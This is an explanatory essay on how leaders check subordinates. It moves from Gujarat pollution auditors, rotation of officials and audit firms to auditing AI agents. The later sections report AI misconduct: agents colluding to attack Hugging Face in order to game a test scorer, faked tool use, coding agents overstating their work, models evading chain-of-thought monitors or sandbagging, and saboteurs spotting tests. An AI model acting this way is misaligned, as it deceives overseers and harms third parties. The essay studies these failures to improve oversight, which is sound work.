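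In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement, with the regulator's help, at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 plants chosen at random followed new rules, and the other 240 kept the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central pool at first paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. Staff from engineering colleges visited without warning to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

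Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still audited under the old rules. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 73 percent of readings just below the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it), but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. The colleges found 59 percent above the limit, while the auditors had reported 7 percent. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

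Under the new rules, the share of such false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement did not come just from attracting auditors who were more honest.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's habit of seldom threatening to close plants that were slightly over the limit, but usually threatening or cutting off those that exceeded it more than tenfold. The size of the reduction is less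 certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old rules had extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest one percent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, even if someone often repeats the readings. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing more work.

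There is some evidence about two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the repeat readings. When the bonus began, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, but all the auditors under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so another change could have contributed. The evidence on repeat readings is tentative. Auditors seem to have become more accurate at plants under the old rules soon after the colleges had repeated their readings at another such plant.

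Higher pay alone probably did not make the auditors honest, because doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 rupees more per plant, and the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees more than plants had been paying. The safest course for a leader is to adopt all the changes together.

The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. On 23 January 2015 the regulator changed its rules so that all such auditors would be randomly assigned and their work double-checked, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. The experiment lasted only two years, however, and the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors, so a leader who relies on a second team of checkers should occasionally send a third.

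Random assignment suits work that any qualified person can do, such as sampling a chimney, but it suits other posts less well. Koss's *Political Geography of Empire* describes how the Kangxi emperor's personnel board filled county posts in China by drawing lots. This curbed intrigue at court but could put a novice in charge of a vital county. From 1723 the Yongzheng emperor exempted important posts, beginning with key stations along the Grand Canal, and let provincial governors fill them. The governors could consider experience, but they could also take bribes. A leader can reduce both problems by drawing lots among people who have already shown they can do the job.

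### Keeping officials away from home

Chinese governments also tried to limit appointed officials' local ties. Under the *rule of avoidance*, which dates back to the Han dynasty about two thousand years ago, officials could not serve where they came from. The Qing version barred centrally appointed officials from serving in their native provinces. County magistrates also moved to a new post every three years, according to SamuraiWiki (2015), a reference site run by enthusiasts.

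A magistrate from elsewhere had no relatives to favour in the county, but he often did not speak the local dialect and had to rely on people who did. Brown (2025) points out in *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up* that lower-ranking local officials were exempt from the rule requiring outsiders, outnumbered the magistrates and often stayed longer.

These local officials included the yin-yang officers, who chose lucky dates for government ceremonies and supervised the county's fortune-tellers. In 1903 an official in Sichuan reported that such officers were extorting fees from the fortune-tellers, often more than ten times the legal amount. The rule had kept outsiders in the top posts but left much of the daily power with people who never moved. A leader who rotates the chief inspector but not the deputy who keeps the files may get the same result.

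### Rotation in the laboratory

In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested whether changing partners reduces bribery. Pairs of volunteers in Bonn, most of them students, played a game for money. One player acted as a firm and the other as an official, but the instructions never mentioned bribery.

In each of 30 rounds, the firm could offer the official a payment of up to nine points, which tripled in value if the official accepted it. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave the firm and the official 36 points each, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 points and the official 30 but took three points from each of the 16 other participants. Each accepted payment carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose everything.

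An official who takes the bribe and then decides honestly earns six points more than one who keeps the bargain. If the official has the same partner every round, though, cheating the firm may end the bribes. Officials have much less to lose by cheating when their partners change, and a firm that expects this has less reason to pay.

Abbink matched the pairs at random every round and compared the results with an earlier experiment that had used fixed pairs. The average offer fell from 2.93 points to 1.65, and the share of corrupt decisions fell from 43 to 14 percent. Officials with changing partners were also less likely to reciprocate when they received an offer.

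Two later experiments found similar effects on officials. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that players in both countries reciprocated bribes less often when matched with strangers. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered a bribe, but fewer officials accepted one and fewer made bad decisions as a result.

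Real offices rotate people every few years, which leaves time for a corrupt relationship to form. Real firms also know whom they are dealing with, and a departing official can introduce them to his successor. Abbink also left out the costs of rotation, such as training and lost experience.

### Changing a company's auditor

Company auditors face the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, because the company they audit pays them. Duflo and colleagues note that after Enron's collapse, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. An American listed company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely, though a new partner must take charge of the audit after five years.

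The European Union went further, and since 2016 it has required banks, insurers and listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years. Member states may allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly.

The evidence on whether rotation improves audits is mixed. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud by American companies was more likely in an auditor's first three years, and found no sign that it became more likely after a long tenure. New auditors may miss things because they do not yet know the company. But these companies chose when to change auditors, and a company planning a fraud has a reason to change.

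From 2006 to 2010, South Korea made listed companies change audit firms every six years. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) found no significant change in audit quality, although the audits took longer and cost more.

Changing only the partner looks more promising. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied China, where partners also must hand over after five years. Auditors there made companies correct their draft accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partner may have become more careful because a successor would soon see the work. The rest of the team can stay, so the audit firm also loses less of what it knows about the company.

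### How long a checker should stay

A leader might use a simple calculation to weigh an inspector's local knowledge against his distance from the people he inspects. Suppose an honest inspector finds 40 percent of the frauds in a district in his first year, 60 percent in his second and 70 percent in each later year. Each year there is some chance that people in the district win him over. If they do, he finds nothing from the next year on.

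| Length of term | Average share of frauds found if the yearly chance of capture is 5 percent | If it is 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| 3 years | 53 percent | 47 percent |
| 5 years | 55 percent | 44 percent |
| 10 years | 52 percent | 34 percent |

One-year terms waste much of what inspectors learn. If capture is unlikely, terms of three to ten years give similar results. If capture is likely, three years is best and ten is worse than one. A leader who doesn't know how likely capture is should favour three to five years, unless the work takes much longer to learn.

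A leader can also reduce the loss of knowledge at each handover by having inspectors work in pairs and replacing only one at a time. The one who stays can teach the newcomer, and the newcomer can ask why the pair has never looked into something. Good records help too, provided the new inspector rechecks a few old cases instead of trusting the file.

### When the leader is the problem

All these arrangements protect the checker from subordinates but not from the leader, who can still dismiss the checker or suppress or ignore a finding. Three common remedies each solve only part of this problem.

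A *second master* is another body that the checker must inform, as US inspectors general must inform Congress. Having one makes findings harder to suppress. But the second master may not care, may be controlled by the leader's party, or may be unable to protect the checker, as Congress was unable to protect inspectors general in 2025. In a company, the second master is usually the board's audit committee, which is of little use if the chief executive picks its members.

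*Publication* does not rely on any one body. Once a finding is public, the leader cannot withdraw it, and anyone harmed by the problem can use it. Critics can also check the checker's work. But publication makes managers more guarded, so it suits finished investigations better than early warnings. Some findings must also stay secret, such as covert test results that show how to get a weapon past airport screeners.

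With *fixed tenure*, the leader cannot dismiss the checker before the term ends except for serious misconduct. The head of the US Government Accountability Office serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot remove him. A single term is safer than a renewable one, because a checker who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides it. Fixed tenure also makes a lazy or biased checker hard to remove. The leader may still cut the office's budget or access to records, so the rules have to protect those as well.

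A leader who mainly wants the truth about subordinates may only need to give checkers fixed terms of three to five years. Checkers can then report bad news without fear of losing their jobs, and the findings can stay private. Owners or citizens who also want protection from the leader need the checkers to answer to someone besides the leader as well, or the findings to be published.

Choosing, paying and rotating checkers well can't make a leader act on their reports, as the unheeded warnings about waiting times at Veterans Affairs show. But a leader can promise in advance to answer each recommendation in writing by a set date, with a reason for every refusal. The leader can then still refuse a recommendation, but not just by leaving the report unread.

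## Who can check AI subordinates

In some organizations AI agents now do much of the work and also write the reports on it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks, and that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, holds this figure against it. An agent may change a program, test the change and report that the tests passed. A manager who reads only that report is relying on the regular channel, as he would with a human programmer.

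Reviewers can rarely read the underlying record. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people had six days on site to examine about 1,300 transcripts from a single incident at the AI company OpenAI. The transcripts recorded what individual agents did and wrote, and many ran to several million tokens, the words and word fragments that AI models process. Even if they had averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

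People can still find common faults by reading a random sample of transcripts. But if only one of 1,300 transcripts contains a serious deception, someone who reads ten has less than a 1 percent chance of finding it. Other AI models therefore do much of the checking.

### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic tried having one AI supervise another on a small scale, at a shop in its office lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, at first gave discounts to almost anyone who pressed for one. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

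The number of discounts then fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items by half. But when Claudius asked to treat particular customers leniently, the manager refused more than 100 requests and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the whole sale, whereas a discount costs only part of it. A leader who tracked only discounts would have overestimated the improvement.

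Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

The shop started to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager. It gives more credit to better tools and to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. We can't separate these effects, because Anthropic changed several things at once and its employees were getting tired of haggling. We also can't tell from the trial whether a manager built on a different model would have been stricter.

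### Different companies, similar mistakes

Two checkers have *correlated errors* if they tend to miss the same things because they share a source, an interest or a design. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how common this is among AI models. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same one of the three wrong options 60 percent of the time on average, against a third of the time by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

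Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but a shared company explained only a little of the agreement, adding about two percentage points on HELM and nearly seven on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A leader who buys the two most accurate models may therefore get two that fail on the same cases.

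Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the others' answers. The graders accepted wrong answers that matched their own, so they overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong. An organization that saves money by having an old model check a new one can expect it to mark many correct answers as wrong.

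*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two very accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Goel and colleagues used a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gave each answer. They had AI judges mark other models' work, with one judge marking about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models, and found that judges favoured models similar to themselves.

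The earlier formula for several checkers shows how much this can matter, but it requires *c*, the share of cases on which all the checkers fail together. The 60 percent figure is not *c*, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Kim and colleagues report *c* for one pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer. The two were wrong together on about 22 percent of the questions, and on those they gave the same answer more than 99 percent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

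In the table, a wrong answer counts as a missed error and *c* is set at 0.22. Each checker is also assumed to separately miss 10 percent of the remaining cases.

| Number of checkers | Errors missed if the checkers are as alike as that pair | Errors missed if equally good checkers fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.8 percent | 29.8 percent |
| 2 | 22.8 percent | 8.9 percent |
| 3 | 22.1 percent | 2.6 percent |

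This pair was unusually alike, and answering exam questions differs from reviewing a colleague's work. Current models would also get fewer of these questions wrong. But a leader can't assume that a model from another company will give an independent opinion. Kim and colleagues advise testing each combination of model and judge on cases where people already know the right answer. Adding a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment is safer still.

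### When the other agents join in

An AI checker might also recognize misconduct and not report it. The incident METR investigated gives some idea of how agents treat each other when nobody has told them to check anything.

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. About 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, which the test's designers had not intended. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

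About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. They also developed a hierarchy that nobody at OpenAI had set up. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

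More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they recognized that it was unethical and outside their tasks, but they wanted to help their "peers". One agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out.

This was collusion without any payment, but the 90 percent figure does not measure how often an AI checker would keep quiet. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and all were trying to fool the same scorer. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. An agent with separate instructions and a person to report to might behave differently. A leader can test a checker by having another agent repeatedly break a rule on purpose, in different ways, and counting how often the checker reports it.

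### How METR investigated

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board.

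METR then tested whether it had the full record. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, and concluded that its transcripts covered well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Any investigator who depends on files from the organization they are investigating can use the same method.

OpenAI still controlled much of the inquiry. It set the dates the inquiry covered, and the agreed questions left out its safeguards and its own handling of the incident. It could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved, search the training data,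 read full transcripts and interview staff.

METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its findings, and the admission makes them more credible. But the admission also shows that a company can influence an unpaid investigator, because the company decides whether to invite the investigator back.

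The team also had to depend on AI checkers, delegating most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies made up about 5 percent of the attackers. These analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages, missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

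In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, which METR had review the episode, suggested that the first had been too harsh because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no evidence that its analysis agents lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. METR might have learned more by giving a sample of the transcripts to another company's model, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this would have caught only some of the shared errors.

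### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). These *embedded evaluators* would have much the same access as employees. According to The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*, they would verify that the company follows its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

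By 15 October six METR employees were working inside Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes their access as roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, except that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was removed.

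Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. One weakness is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank does not choose its examiners. Another is the number of people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes that large banks get whole teams, and predicts that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up. Krell works for a vendor, but the amount of material in the Hugging Face case supports his prediction.

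METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for such work, and it has publicly criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. The report relied partly on a survey that METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing.

Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, looks less independent. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no Anthropic shares and not to depend on the company financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of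 evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They have a good case, since Arthur Andersen's other work for Enron, which it audited, created the same conflict.

OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company says they will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise because they are brief pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and no evaluator will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

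Apollo, for example, has six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Employees may in any case be reluctant to talk. Earlier that autumn OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right about the three, any such fear makes the evaluators' work harder, because they need employees to tell them which of a million files to open.

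### Government testers and the law

Governments appoint and pay the staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, so these testers do not depend on AI companies for their salaries. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses that could let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using, and its attack worked about half the time. But the testing agreements were voluntary, so OpenAI could decide what the testers saw.

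| Outside checker | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI |
| METR, inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic |
| Faculty, inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Government institutes | Governments | Governments | The company, by voluntary agreement |

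In every row the company controls access. In September 2026, the largest American AI companies agreed to outside audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the accord is voluntary too, so they still control access. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but only after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

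Legislation could give checkers a right to inspect before that. Anthropic has backed state bills in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). The Decoder describes all three as transparency bills and reports that Amodei no longer considers transparency enough. He wants qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and a government agency that can block or withdraw a dangerous model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that federal law also require audits and embedded evaluators.

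Such a law would still have to decide who chooses and pays the auditors. Leaving both to the AI companies would repeat the system under which factories in Gujarat bought favourable pollution reports. A public body could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all developers, much as the Gujarat experiment paid auditors from a central pool. Finding enough auditors may be harder. Gujarat could choose at random from established audit firms, but only a handful of small groups can currently investigate a leading AI company, and several of them already work with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

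## What a check on AI staff can see

Even an auditor whom nobody can dismiss learns little from an agent's own summary of its work. A leader who doubts a programmer's report can watch the programmer work. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is to read its *action log*, a record of every file it opened and every command it ran. Many agents also produce a *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before they act or answer. Someone with access to the model itself can examine the calculations inside it, though these are much harder to interpret.

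### Reading the log instead of the summary

The software that runs the agent keeps the log, so the agent does not normally write it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the log with the agent's final report in about 5,100 sessions in which developers used coding agents. A report mentioned about one action in eleven. An AI model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

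A report doesn't need to list every file, so brevity alone is not a fault. But reports were equally thin whether or not the developer had to correct the work, so a thin report is not a warning sign. Reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as the work departed further from it, so a manager who reads such a report may learn what the agent meant to do rather than what it did.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same public collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent. They also studied 339 claims that agents had taken back after users challenged them, and 69 percent of these overstated success. In one case, an agent said its change ensured that a program's database tables would exist. The agent discovered that its new routine threw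 away every instruction it was supposed to run only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI models on ordinary review tasks, such as checking a payments program before release, with defects planted in the files. The logs showed which files each agent had read, and a file counted as read if the agent had read even one line of it.

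| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something in every file | 32 percent | 32 percent |
| Skipped files and said so | 13 percent | 77 percent |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 19 percent | 42 percent |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 36 percent | 58 percent |

The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their readers knew someone had to look again. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, so these rates do not describe all agent work. A simple program can catch this kind of false claim by comparing the list of files with the log, and any organization that uses agents for reviews should run one.

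Other claims, such as "the repair works", require judgment. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the report, the log and a checklist of common false claims. It scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed falsehoods and wrong accusations, and about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. A checker that caught 92 percent of the bad reports and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the good ones would score about 93. If 37 percent of reports were bad, 92 percent of the checker's flags would be right, but if only 5 percent were bad, about half would be wrong.

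A weaker checker can accept far too many unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a smaller model judge the claims that simple matching could not settle. In a sample of 99, it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader of the same log found unsupported.

The log can also mislead if the agent can write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained clear evidence of faked tool use. The organization should keep the log on a system the agent cannot change and occasionally compare it with a separate source, such as a server's record of who connected.

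### Reading the reasoning

A log may show that an agent deleted a test but not why. The chain of thought sometimes gives the reason, and OpenAI uses AI monitors to read it. But when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's phrase "substantial decrease".

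According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade.

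In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better aligned. That may be right, but if the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from reasoning that reveals less. Similarly, when inspectors find less wrongdoing, their leader can't be sure that less occurred.

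OpenAI's Astra model uses looped transformers, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). These pass their work through the same layers several times before producing each word. Several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about the chance that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

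Companies that buy agents may have little reasoning to read. Only 11.5 percent of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, probably because the software had kept only a summary.

### Searching for a planted fault

A blind audit can measure how much an auditor gains from looking inside a model. One team plants a fault in the model, and another searches for it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model pursues high scores in training even when that conflicts with what its developers want.

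*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts their access with that of the fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read the replies. Most companies that buy a model have no more access than the fourth team had.

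The experiment is weak evidence on its own because only one team had the lower level of access. It also cannot separate the value of access to the weights from the value of access to the data. Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that tools for examining the model's internals and a search of its training data were both key to winning. A single AI auditor succeeded in only 13 percent of attempts and tended to get stuck on an early idea. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 percent.

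Examining a model's internals does not always help an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with planted behaviours and had an AI auditor investigate each one without access to the training data. Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. Tools for examining the model's internals did less well, and one hindered the auditor by leading models to admit to faults they did not have, which the auditor then wasted time on.

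Goyal and colleagues found that how much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals depends on what the audit is testing. Extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access when auditors measured whether a small model treated two groups differently. To detect lies by four large language models, auditors needed some internal access, but seeing more layers added little. A leader negotiating with an AI supplier can therefore start from what the audit has to establish, and may be able to accept more queries in place of some access.

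Even with deep access, auditors may fail against a model trained to fool them. Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had auditors examine five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). In the first round, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three models that were not hiding abilities. After they were allowed to train the models further, they classified two correctly.

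Anthropic's auditors did better against models that did not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work and two harmless ones. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. On its own, it caught only one of the three saboteurs, but a researcher who reviewed its results identified all five models correctly within two hours.

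The AI auditor's notes on individual transcripts nearly always recorded the sabotage, but its overall report on two of the models left it out, and those models' average scores looked normal. Information was lost on its way up, much as Downs said happens in bureaucracies. The researcher found the missing evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for suspicious behaviour, and any leader who receives an AI auditor's report can do the same.

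### Tests that the agent recognizes

A covert test works only if the subject takes it for ordinary work. *Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six publicly available models it examined distinguished internally between tests and real use.

It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's chain of thought changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found small effects at most in a similar experiment in 2026, but they used different models, so both results may be right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting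 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

A saboteur can pass a test by behaving well, so an auditor who sees only its actions may learn little from the result. In one test, someone claiming emergency powers ordered one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs to release another AI model without permission. The saboteur's reasoning included the question "Is this real or a test?" and the observation that, in a test, refusing would build trust and might give it more freedom for sabotage later. The saboteur then looked up the claimed authority, found that no such authority existed, and refused.

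Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 percent of ordinary cases but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of the tests, it will fail only 2 percent of them. Running a thousand tests will make the leader's estimate more precise, but it will still be close to 2 percent instead of 10. If the agent recognizes every test, it will pass them all. A failure is still informative, because an agent that breaks a rule when it thinks someone is watching will probably break it at other times too.

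Human staff also learn to spot tests, but when one cashier recognizes a mystery shopper, the chain can still test the others. When one copy of a model recognizes a test, the other copies probably will too. A leader can reduce the problem by building tests from the organization's own past work. Smyth and colleagues used plain requests and the software that customers use, and the agents still made many false claims. If agents are more careful when they suspect a test, they make false claims even more often in real work.

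### Confessions

A palace memorial let an official tell the emperor privately what his regular reports left out. OpenAI tried something similar with *confessions*, which it described in December 2025. It trained a version of GPT-5 to write a second report after its main answer that stated whether it had broken any rules. According to *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a separate AI model judged each confession and rewarded it only for accuracy, whether or not GPT-5 had misbehaved.

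Four OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compared this to giving the model an "anonymous tip line" where it can turn itself in. The model keeps any reward it earned by misbehaving, so it loses nothing by confessing. An employer could hardly offer a person the same terms, since a manager who admitted stealing would expect to lose the money and his job.

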